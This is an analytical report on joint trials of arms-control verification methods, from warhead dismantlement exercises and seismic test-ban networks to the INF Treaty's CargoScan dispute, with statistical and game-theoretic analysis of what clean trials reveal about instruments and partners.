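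### Plutonium under international inspection

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996. The two states wanted to place surplus plutonium and uranium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA inspection, to guarantee that neither would put it back into weapons. They could already submit material for inspection voluntarily, but they could also withdraw it. Much of the surplus was still in secret forms, and they had to keep those forms secret from the IAEA's inspectors as well as from each other.

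The negotiators first had to decide how much to verify. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes the four options in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The least demanding was to accept only material that no longer had any secret properties. The most demanding was to follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The parties chose to accept secret components without trying to establish that they came from warheads. This made the project manageable but left the initialisation problem unsolved.

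Specialists then built and demonstrated a prototype information barrier for plutonium. They did no comparable work on uranium, although the initiative was meant to cover it. For authentication, they considered letting the IAEA build the instruments, but the two states could have taken 18 months to review them. They preferred to have the states build several copies. The IAEA would take one copy away to examine it and would seal the others.

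By November 2001, according to Shea, Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA. But the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors, and the project ended in 2002 after nearly 200 meetings. Cliff and colleagues add that the Americans wanted to submit whole *pits*, the plutonium cores of warheads, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first.

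The project's working group was too optimistic when it reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, cites Shea as saying that instrument authentication remained unresolved. The parties had also not decided what to do if a container failed the test. A red light could mean cheating or a faulty detector, and the inspector would have no readings to show which. No treaty has used the system, although Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, believe that the model contract could still be a basis for one.

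### Britain and Norway swap roles

From 2007, Britain and Norway explored whether a state without nuclear weapons could help to check that a nuclear power was dismantling its warheads. The two countries are allies, so the distrust in their trials was mostly simulated, but there was real distrust between the nuclear powers and the many other states that doubted they would ever disarm.

Britain could not show Norway a real warhead, so in June 2009 the two countries swapped roles at a mock weapons plant in Norway. The Norwegians played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that the inspectors used a jointly designed information barrier four times and got the right answer each time. Both teams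 ended the exercise highly confident that they had met their obligations.

They had also found many weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The hosts had too few escorts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Covers over secret tools could have concealed nuclear material. The hosts supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and the teams only pretended to authenticate it. The inspectors tracked the object carefully through the building, but nothing they did could prove that it was the type of bomb the hosts had declared.

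In December 2010 the two countries tried again at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with Norway as the inspector. The organisers told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering help. The Norwegians received no building plans and could not find out how the containers were made, so they could not judge whether seals or a radiation detector would work on them. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, says the inspectors left unsure how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantling process. The high confidence of 2009 had evidently depended a good deal on the host's help.

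In 2012 the team tested the information barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then made it more accurate. By 2015 it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but it did not yet measure mass. Both governments still called it a research tool, and no treaty has used it.

### Allies measure real warheads

Britain and the United States could run more realistic trials because a 1958 agreement allows them to share secret information about nuclear weapons. If an information barrier failed, the secrets would reach only people allowed to see them. A joint report by Britain and NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, describes the first 15 years of this work. The two countries began measuring British warheads and components together in April 2001.

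In June 2005, at Lawrence Livermore, specialists measured objects in sealed containers without knowing what was inside. The organisers then gave them treaty-style declarations, and the specialists judged whether their readings were consistent with each one, inconsistent with it or inconclusive. Each technique confirmed some, but not all, of the declared attributes. Combining techniques would confirm more but could also reveal more secrets. The technology was also not always ready for use in a plant, and in a 2008 exercise a physicist did the information barrier's job by hand.

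The largest exercise ended in November 2011 with the dismantling of a mock warhead that contained real nuclear material and imitation explosives. Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, explain that the Americans played the inspecting country and the British played the host. The two teams had spent 18 months negotiating the rules, but they still disagreed about authentication.

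The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell's account of the dispute. The inspectors expected to check the equipment as they saw fit, without giving reasons. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a badly done check could make an honest country look like a cheat. The inspectors found the hosts' questions intrusive, and the hosts took the inspectors' refusals as a sign that they were not sincere about cooperating. If close allies can lose confidence in each other during an exercise, rivals would probably find it even harder to maintain trust.

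At a 2014 workshop, the two countries reviewed what had gone wrong, and support grew for designing equipment jointly from the start. They were already taking this approach with a radiation monitor for people and objects entering or leaving a plant. Research and later exercises have drawn on the work, but no treaty has adopted the methods.

### Exercises with many countries

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification brings more states into this work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, leads it with the US State Department. The partnership had 25 member countries when the organisation's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* described it. Like the British–Norwegian trials, it addresses distrust between states with and without nuclear weapons, not between two particular rivals.

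The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) held five exercises and demonstrations in 2018 and 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*. At Chalk River in Canada, members watched experimental techniques for checking whether weapons-grade material was present, CBRNE Central reported. France and Germany organised a fuller rehearsal in September 2019 and another in April 2022. Hiroshima for Peace explains that the inspectors had to make sure nobody diverted nuclear material while the hosts dismantled a warhead out of their sight.

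In the simplest version of this task, a container holding nuclear material and explosives goes into the room, and two containers come out, one with the nuclear material and one with the explosives. The joint American and British report ranks the checks by difficulty. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that some nuclear material is in the right container. Confirming that none is in the other is harder, because shielding can block the signal. The hardest check is confirming that all the nuclear material is in the right container, and the technology to measure this directly was not fully developed. Without it, inspectors have to search everywhere else the material could be.

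### Why no treaty uses these methods

The main reason is political. Neither the Black Sea experiment nor the Trilateral Initiative led to an agreement that would have used its methods, and governments have shown little interest in a new one. Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens* (2026), a news report on SIPRI's latest yearbook, says that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025. Specialists can still practise, though they have no treaty to prepare for. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), for example, reported in April on a tabletop exercise about verifying warheads.

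Cost seems less important. In 1997 the US Energy Department estimated that preparing its plants and hosting a first inspection would take one to two years and cost $2.5 million to $12 million, depending on how much access inspectors had. Cliff and colleagues report that the department also expected a significant impact on its weapons plants. Monitoring would be difficult at the dismantling plant because the rooms were scattered across the site and shared space with other work.

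The inspection methods are still unfinished, even for a government that wants such a treaty. In the Black Sea, rivals measured a real warhead, but without an information barrier. The British and Americans have tested barriers on secret objects, but they are allies who are allowed to see each other's secrets. The British and Norwegians used a barrier in a full rehearsal, but with a piece of cobalt in place of a warhead. None of these trials combined a rival inspector, a real warhead and an instrument that both sides had checked.

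The initialisation problem may also require more access than hosts have been willing to give. The 1997 study concluded that inspectors might have to follow a warhead from a military base to be sure that it was genuine, and might also have to compare its radiation with that of its parts after dismantling. Following the warhead from its base would extend inspections beyond the dismantling plant to military sites.

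Further laboratory work cannot solve all of this in advance. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a general-purpose instrument may not be readily usable under a particular treaty, because the design depends on what the host declares, which rooms inspectors may enter and what equipment they may bring. Engineers therefore need at least the outline of an agreement before they can finish the instrument. But a government that does not want an agreement can point to the lack of a proven method, as the US government did over cruise missiles.

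Shea proposed starting with plutonium already removed from weapons. Shea thought Russia and the United States could negotiate agreements within a few months if each country could decide what to submit and when, and if the arrangements came into force in stages. Inspectors could then use information barriers under a binding agreement without having to prove that any object was a warhead.

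## Do treaties with rehearsals come into use sooner?

Governments have tested ways of inspecting warheads for decades, but no treaty uses them. The INF Treaty of 1987 took effect in under six months, although the two sides had never tried out its instruments together. Treaties also differ in how many states have to ratify them and how much those states want them, so these two cases alone don't show that trials are useless. It is fairer to look separately at each part of the wait before a treaty comes into use.

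### Rehearsing a worldwide seismic network

To monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests, states need seismic stations all over the world and a way to pool their data quickly. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design such a system. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the idea to two Swedish researchers, who had decided after a meeting in 1973 that occasional gatherings of experts would achieve nothing. The group later ran three worldwide technical tests, known as GSETT-1, 2 and 3.

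The group designed its first system for telex. Analysts at each station would read a few numbers off the recording, such as a wave's arrival time and strength, and send them over the network that weather services used. They would send the recording itself, the *waveform*, only on request. In GSETT-1, a test in late 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged the basic readings and three data centres analysed them. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* says the test gave the group useful experience but showed that equipment and standards needed more work. This is an insiders' account, since Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who wrote it, all worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, and Ringdal was the expert group's scientific secretary.

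The Soviet delegation had preferred small steps. In July 1986, a year after Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador proposed that countries exchange waveforms and process them at international centres. GSETT-2 tested this for 42 days in the spring of 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries. Data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed the data and merged their results into a single bulletin.

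The communications worked well, but the analysis was uneven. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported that all four centres found only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins. Analysts could match fewer than half of the reported wave arrivals to an event. Most bulletins came out a day or two after their seven-day deadline, and a few were at least 15 days late. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many small quarry blasts there and covered Africa and South America poorly.

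The group concluded that the final system should have only one data centre. It also needed better software. The usual method was to guess an event's location and then search for combinations of signals that fitted the guess. NORSAR's scientists had developed an alternative that lays a grid over the area of interest. For each grid point, a computer adds up the detections that would fit an event there and declares an event when the total passes a threshold.

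GSETT-3 began on 1 January 1995 with a single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia. Primary stations sent it data continuously, and auxiliary stations supplied more on request to refine an event's location. The test ran for five years and listed 99,212 events in its reviewed bulletins. North and Stead record that a permanent centre in Vienna took over on 20 February 2000.

The first two tests left out how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, a question that mattered greatly to governments. In its 1991 report, the conference acknowledged that the group had not yet addressed it. GSETT-2 produced the first shared data set for studying the question.

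### What the tests gave the treaty

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, and the United Nations adopted the text in September 1996. The expert group had presented its plan for GSETT-3 in March 1994, and the negotiators saw that they could save a lot of money by transferring the GSETT-3 data centre to the new treaty organisation. They drew most of their list of 50 primary seismic stations from those in GSETT-3, and accepted the group's proposal for 120 auxiliary stations with slight changes.

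The treaty's other monitoring methods are a good comparison because the same governments chose them at the same time. Three of them had no comparable history of international tests: sampling the air for radioactive material, listening for low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and listening for sound in the oceans. Experts first had to agree on what each could achieve, but the treaty includes all three, with 151 stations between them, so a method could be included without a long joint trial. The negotiators left out satellites, optical sensors and detectors for electromagnetic pulses. Ringdal and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of shared experience, but a dedicated satellite system would also have been extremely expensive.

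The tests probably made the seismic network ready sooner. Ringdal (1996) called seismic monitoring the most developed of the four methods and gave the expert group much of the credit. But seismology also had a head start, since by 1970 the United States had spent about $450 million on a research programme for detecting underground tests.

The test-ban treaty has never entered into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the same conference had just finished negotiating, could enter into force once any 65 states ratified it. By 1996 it was approaching that number without the two countries that held most of the weapons. To avoid a similar outcome, the test-ban negotiators required ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors. Eight of those states had still not ratified in 2021, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

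The monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. By late 2021 the treaty's preparatory organisation had certified 303 of 337 planned facilities, and the network had detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The organisation had 340 staff in July 2025, and its budgets since 1997 totalled about $3.1 billion (CTBTO (2025)). States can use a monitoring system every day before its treaty takes effect if they are willing to pay for it and share the data.

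### Practising an inspection in Jordan

However, no state can request an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, so the organisation can only rehearse them. It held a large field exercise in 2008 and a more realistic one in Jordan in November and December 2014. The 2014 exercise manager told IPS, a news agency, that the earlier one had been "only a test drive around the block".

*Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes the second exercise. In the scenario, monitoring stations had recorded a magnitude 4 tremor and radioactive xenon from "Maridia", an imaginary country beside the Dead Sea. Forty inspectors had to search 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows, in five weeks instead of the permitted 130 days. They used 15 of the treaty's 17 techniques, starting with flights and visual searches. They identified 29 places of interest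 and narrowed these to two before bringing in drilling equipment. At an old quarry, they found xenon and argon isotopes in soil gas. One expert called this strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, but Maridia still maintained that there had been an earthquake.

The people playing Maridia were fairly obstructive. They closed off part of the quarry, citing security risks, and held up the drilling equipment for several days. When a cap came off a pipe in an inspector's hand, they threatened to bar the team from the site. The organisers also learned of problems that no laboratory test would have shown, such as rodents chewing through cables almost every day.

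One exercise cannot establish that trying to hide a nuclear explosion is "absolutely hopeless", which is how the head of the organisation described it afterwards, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*. The organisers had written evidence into the scenario, and a real explosion might leak no gas if the rock above it stayed sealed, although Mackby says this would be unusual. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it when they took part in the exercise, and none of them had ratified it by 2021.

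### Chemical plants and strategic missiles

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, states mostly tested the draft rules at home. West Germany's trial in February 1989 followed a working paper from the previous September, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1989). By June 1989, the negotiators had received a final report on the national trials (UN, *National trial inspections*, 1989). Egypt reported on a trial of its own, and France held a second one. West Germany also tried a *challenge inspection*, in which one country demands access to a suspicious site in another, and sent its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) to the conference.

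Negotiators could learn from such trials whether the rules worked in a real factory and how much commercial information inspectors would see, but not how a rival would behave. They finished the text in 1992, and states began signing it in January 1993. Collecting the required 65 ratifications and bringing the treaty into force took until April 1997, and better inspection rules could do little to speed this up.

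The United States and the Soviet Union planned a more direct rehearsal for START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. In September 1989 they signed the *Agreement on Principles of Implementing Trial Verification and Stability Measures* so that they could begin some measures before they finished negotiating the treaty. Secretary of State James Baker and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze met that month in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where they also agreed on the chemical weapons experiment and on advance notice of major exercises by their strategic forces. According to the US Department of Defense (1989), the agreement on exercises took effect on 1 January 1990. That was 19 months before START was ready to sign, so the two governments had started using one useful measure from the larger package early. The agreement was binding and had no end date, which made it more than a trial.

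START entered into force only in December 1994, after a delay that no trial could have prepared for. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, leaving strategic weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia, and all four states had to join the treaty.

### The INF Treaty and the X-ray dispute

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Ratification was slow in the US Senate, and supporters feared election-year politics would delay it until 1989. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), the Moscow summit at the end of May 1988 forced a vote, and the Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5. The treaty entered into force on 1 June, and inspections began about a month later. A Soviet official said the Americans carried out 108 inspections in the first six weeks (FAS). The American teams had held mock inspections that spring, but the two countries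 had not tested the treaty's equipment together.

Most early inspectors needed little equipment beyond measuring tapes. The missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, was harder to monitor. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed letting the Americans scan wagons to measure the missile inside. The Americans chose an X-ray system called CargoScan and did not consider their monitoring of the plant fully operational without it.

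A year after the treaty took effect, the Soviets still had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, finish the building for it and agree to the operating procedures (FAS). In December 1989 the two governments signed a detailed memorandum on the system's requirements and installation. American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared it ready. But in late February Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of the magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety.

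On 1 March the Americans asked to scan a wagon with a missile in it, and the Soviets refused. The wagon sat in a heated building for eight days while the Americans watched it constantly. On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking it away. The American commander declared that his government had been denied its rights and demanded to look inside the canister. The Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left that day without a scan. Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. FAS reports that they settled the matter in five days and that CargoScan was working by the end of the month, 22 months after the treaty entered into force.

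The same objections would probably have come up earlier in a joint trial, when no missile was waiting at the gate. Tape storage and X-ray safety are practical matters, and the experts resolved them quickly once they met at the site. But the Soviets may have been stalling for other reasons, in which case they could have stalled over a trial too. FAS's account comes from the American inspection agency's history, so it is less informative about Soviet motives.

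The two sides handled another instrument more cautiously. American inspectors wanted to use neutron detectors to check that canisters at former SS-20 bases held single-warhead SS-25s rather than three-warhead SS-20s. In the summer of 1989 an American team took reference readings from both types at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them on the spot. Inspectors compared later readings with these, as FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains. The Soviets had to open any canister whose reading differed by more than 50 per cent, plus one canister chosen at random. This was in effect a small joint experiment, carried out after the treaty had entered into force.

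### The cases side by side

| Treaty or method | First trial | Signature | Entry into force | First routine use | Cause of the longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (yield measurement) | August 1988 | July 1974; new protocol June 1990 | December 1990 | Rights applied from mid-1991; the United States never used them | American reluctance to ratify and disputes over verification |
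| Open Skies | January 1990 | March 1992 | January 2002 | August 2002 | Ratification by Russia and Belarus |
| Warhead inspection | 1967 by the United States alone; 1989 between rivals | No treaty | None | None | Little government interest in a treaty |
| Test-ban treaty: seismic network | 1984 | September 1996 | Not in force | February 2000, when Vienna took over | Getting governments to negotiate a ban |
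| Test-ban treaty: on-site inspection | Large field exercise in 2008 | September 1996 | Not in force | None | Missing ratifications |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | By February 1989 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 1997 | Negotiating the text, from 1980 to 1992 |
| START | Agreed September 1989 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 1995 | Breakup of the Soviet Union |
| INF Treaty | No joint trial | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988; CargoScan in March 1990 | Agreeing on how to use CargoScan |

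The INF Treaty took six months from signature to entry into force, START 40 months, the chemical convention 51 and Open Skies 117. Only the INF Treaty had no joint trial, and it was by far the quickest. The number of countries involved explains much of the difference. Two governments had to approve the INF Treaty, while Open Skies needed 20 ratifications and the chemical convention 65.

Long delays also lead to more trials. The Open Skies members made hundreds of test flights because they spent ten years waiting for ratifications, and the test-ban organisation held a practice inspection in Jordan because it could not carry out real ones. A simple comparison of the number of trials with the length of delays would therefore make trials seem to slow treaties down.

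Politics is the hardest influence to separate from the effect of trials. At the Wyoming meeting that produced several of the 1989 agreements, the Soviets also dropped their demand that any START treaty be tied to limits on American missile defences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. That concession did far more for START than trial inspections could have. The same improvement in relations let Soviet seismologists exchange waveforms and attend technical workshops abroad. Governments therefore often held trials when they were already likely to agree, and the treaties that followed might have come just as soon without the trials.

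The exceptions do not make trials look more effective. The seismic experts began work in 1976, when a complete test ban was a distant prospect, and governments did not start negotiating one in earnest for another 18 years. The warhead specialists are still waiting for comparable negotiations. The table also has only eight rows, two of them from the same treaty, so one unusual case could change the overall pattern.

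### Which parts of the wait became shorter

The best evidence that rehearsals help is for procedures. GSETT-2 showed that four data centres working on the same recordings would often disagree, and the experts had replaced them with one before any treaty relied on the system. The parties to the INF Treaty, by contrast, discovered their disagreement about CargoScan while the treaty was in force, and their foreign ministers had to help resolve it. Rehearsals seem to help most with complicated equipment. Inspectors with tape measures started work within a month of the INF Treaty taking effect, without a joint rehearsal.

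Trials also prepared people for later monitoring work. Console says many of the analysts who trained at the Arlington centre went on to work on the permanent system. Real inspections can do the same, and those under the INF Treaty served as a rehearsal for later agreements. START negotiators followed them closely, and *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* reports near-consensus among interviewed experts that lessons from Votkinsk would help in planning sites for START. One lesson was that the Americans would have to import almost everything they ate and used. Harahan writes in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that the American inspection agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994.

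It is harder to tell whether trials made specialists accept a method's accuracy sooner. The seismic tests probably did, since experts from both blocs could see the same data and mistakes. But the test-ban negotiators also accepted three other methods with much less shared experience behind them.

There is little sign that trials sped up ratification. UNIDIR's *On-Site Inspections* (2023) says that the success of INF inspections showed the wider world what on-site inspection could do, and major treaties since then have relied on it. This may have made later agreements easier to negotiate, but it did not get Open Skies through the Russian parliament or the test-ban treaty through the US Senate, which rejected it in 1999.

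A trial can even delay a treaty that has to wait for it. If the INF parties had insisted on a working CargoScan first, they might have missed the Moscow summit and the Senate vote that it forced. They could start without the system because the treaty also let American inspectors check by opening up to eight canisters a year at Votkinsk. The seismic experts avoided the problem by running GSETT-3 while the diplomats were still negotiating.

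## What can a trial prove, and what can it not?

After a joint trial, each government wants to know whether the instrument is accurate, whether the two sides can carry out the procedures, and whether its partner is trustworthy. Trials have helped most with procedures, partly because procedures are the easiest to test. A few days in the field can settle a lot about them, at least for the situations that come up, because it is clear whether a crew got its measurement on schedule, and one failure is enough to expose a fault. Accuracy takes many more trials to establish, and good behaviour in a trial may be very weak evidence of good faith.

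### Counting clean trials

Suppose an instrument misses a fraction p of all breaches. The organisers of a trial stage n breaches, and the instrument detects every one. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which a perfect record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Staged breaches, all detected | Upper limit on the miss rate |
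|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The 1988 experiment had two explosions. If a pass-or-fail instrument were tested only twice and worked both times, it could still miss up to 78 per cent of breaches, at 95 per cent confidence. In 2009 British and Norwegian inspectors got four right answers out of four from their information barrier, but at the same confidence level its error rate could still be as high as 53 per cent.

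An instrument that measures a quantity, such as CORRTEX, provides more information per trial because each reading shows the size of the error. Two readings are still too few to establish its accuracy. If readings are normally distributed around the true value, the instrument's typical error could be more than four times as large as the two readings suggest.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but a single unnoticed problem could affect all sixty readings of the same container in the same room. A common adjustment divides n by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between results. If r is only 0.1, sixty trials provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 5 per cent to nearly 30. Organisers may therefore learn more by changing the site, the weather and the crew than by repeating the same measurement.

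The parties should also agree beforehand how many misses they will tolerate. One miss in 60 independent trials raises the upper limit to 7.7 per cent. Without an agreed threshold, governments can call that result a success or a failure depending on whether they want the treaty.

### When most alarms are false

A monitor's value also depends on how rare breaches are. Suppose it detects 99 per cent of breaches and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks on compliant activity, and one check in 1,000 involves a breach. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

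| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 100 | 99 |
| Compliance | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real. This problem is easy to miss in a trial, because organisers stage many breaches to save time. If half the objects in the trial are breaches, 99 per cent of the alarms from the same instrument will be real.

A second check can help a lot if its errors have different causes. If it were as accurate as the first, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 91 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. An on-site inspection after a suspicious seismic signal would help in this way because it gathers different evidence, but analysing the same data again would not.

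The alternative is a monitor with far fewer false alarms. For half the alarms on the first check to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Showing that a monitor achieves this rate would take about 3,000 checks of compliant activity with no false alarms. A one-off experiment cannot provide that many checks, but a trial period with daily monitoring might.

False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state might comply and still be punished.

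### What a helpful host leaves untested

A host that has agreed to a trial usually wants it to succeed and makes things easy, as the Soviet hosts did in the Black Sea. But a cheater would look for conditions in which the instrument fails.

If there are ten ways to hide a breach, and a monitor always detects nine of them and never the tenth, a trial that chooses among the methods at random will put the detection rate at about 90 per cent. But a cheater who knows about the tenth method will succeed every time. If the trial leaves that method out, even 60 perfect results are no evidence that the monitor can detect it.

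Adversarial testing is meant to find evasion methods that a trial would otherwise miss. The organisers give a team the instrument's design and plenty of time, and ask it to get a breach past the monitor. The rigged laboratory in the 1967 American warhead exercise served a similar purpose, and it exposed weaknesses that an honest host would not have revealed.

If such a team succeeds, the designers know what to fix, but if it fails, they know only that these people did not find a way with this budget. A government could spend much more, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states trying to evade rules on large-scale AI may be extremely capable opponents.

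Rivals will find it hard to do this kind of testing together. A government considering cheating will not demonstrate its best method, and its rival may not want to reveal which methods it can detect. Each could attack its own copy of the instrument in private and report the flaws it wants fixed, but it might keep the most useful ones to itself. A joint trial also lets a potential cheater watch the instrument at work and learn its weaknesses.

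### What a clean trial reveals about the partner

Suppose a government thinks its partner is as likely to be trustworthy as not. A trustworthy partner will pass a trial 99 per cent of the time, with the remaining 1 per cent allowing for accidents. If c is the chance that a would-be cheater also behaves well during the trial, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a partner who passes is trustworthy:

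(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × c)

| Chance that a would-be cheater behaves | Trust after a clean trial | Trust after a failed trial |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 9% |
| 30% | 77% | 1% |

If cheaters nearly always comply during a trial, a clean result should barely change our estimate of how likely a party is to cheat later. The 1988 experiment probably had this problem, since a government that planned to exceed the limit later had good reason to stay under it while its rival's scientists were watching.

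More trials do not necessarily help. If would-be cheaters decided separately in each trial whether to behave, and did so 30 per cent of the time, three clean trials would raise trust to 97 per cent. But a government that has decided to wait for the treaty before cheating will behave in all three, so its rival will learn nothing from the second and third.

The last column of the table shows a risk of easy trials. A clean result adds two percentage points of trust, whereas a failure removes 41, even though an honest partner can fail by accident. If accidents are more common than the example assumes, a failure should count for less, but an angry government may not take that into account. This is a good reason to give trial findings no legal consequences and to let the teams explain what went wrong.

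A trial is better evidence of a partner's competence than of its intentions, since a highly competent partner may still intend to cheat. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies firms that place a trial order to find out whether a supplier in a developing country can handle a large project. Governments can likewise learn from a monitoring trial whether, for example, the other side's crews can drill a straight hole or keep to a timetable.

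### How much good behaviour should cost

The example suggests that a trial reveals more about a partner if a would-be cheater would have to give something up to behave well. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

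*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a two-round game. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. An honest player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 for exploiting the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 for being exploited. A hostile player prefers exploiting the other to mutual cooperation, so it gets 2 for exploiting and 1 if both cooperate, and its other payoffs are the same. The first round corresponds to the trial, and its payoffs are multiplied by α, so a small α means low stakes.

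Let t be the initial probability that the other player is honest. If t is below one half, these payoffs imply that only honest players will cooperate in the first round when

2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t)

If α is below this range, hostile players also cooperate, because they give up little now for a chance to exploit the other side later. If it is above the range, honest players are too afraid of exploitation to cooperate. For t = 1/3, the first round must be worth between two-thirds as much as the second and twice as much, and for t = 0.1, between 20 and 25 per cent as much. More suspicious partners must therefore start smaller and set the stakes much more precisely.

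Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for money in random pairs. At the lowest stakes, honest players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals, so a signal was weak evidence of honesty. At the highest stakes they sent nearly 85 per cent, but many honest players no longer dared to cooperate. As Kydd predicted, pairs of honest players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were in between.

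Kydd had argued that honest players could reassure each other no matter how little they trusted each other at first. But in the experiment, when initial trust was one-third, 60 to 80 per cent of honest pairs still failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for governments, but the experimenters had chosen conditions to favour cooperation.

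In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson is similarly optimistic about longer relationships. In his model, partners jointly choose stakes that start small and grow. Good and bad partners soon reveal which they are, and good ones can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. This suggests running a series of monitoring trials, each putting more at risk than the last. The laboratory results are a reason to expect slower progress than the model predicts.

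A trial that exposes military secrets may harm an honest host as much as a dishonest one, so agreeing to it does not show which kind the host is. To tell them apart, the trial has to require something that mainly a cheater would mind, such as short-notice access to places where it might hide a breach, or a limit that already applies during the trial. By this standard, the halt to Soviet nuclear testing that Gorbachev announced in 1985 was a stronger signal than the 1988 explosion, because a government seeking a military advantage would have wanted to keep testing.

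Large rewards can also make a trial less informative. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and building long-term trust. If passing a trial brings a valuable trade deal, even a cheater has good reason to behave. But Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that states can reassure each other just by keeping up a cooperative appearance, which earlier work had assumed hostile states could do without giving anything up. Their argument suggests that a long trial could build some trust even if each day of it is a weak test.

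### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare largely because monitoring can expose a state's secrets. An agreement has to let the monitoring state learn enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. If any increase in transparency reveals a lot about the monitored state's weaknesses, no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

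In their model, monitoring can deter secret arming if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Monitoring detects an attempt in a given period with probability τ, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. G is the gain from success compared with getting caught, k is the cost of trying, and S is what the two sides together save through an agreement. Future payoffs count for a fraction δ of present ones. The left-hand side is the expected punishment, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Success also leads to punishment because the new weapons become public at once.

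A trial cannot establish that a monitor is good enough in general, because the detection rate required depends on what a cheater would gain (G). Suppose λ = 0.3, G = 10, k = 0.1, S = 6 and δ = 0.95. Monitoring then needs to detect only 26 per cent of attempts in each period, and three clean trials would be enough to support that rate. If G is 13, monitoring needs to detect 47 per cent.

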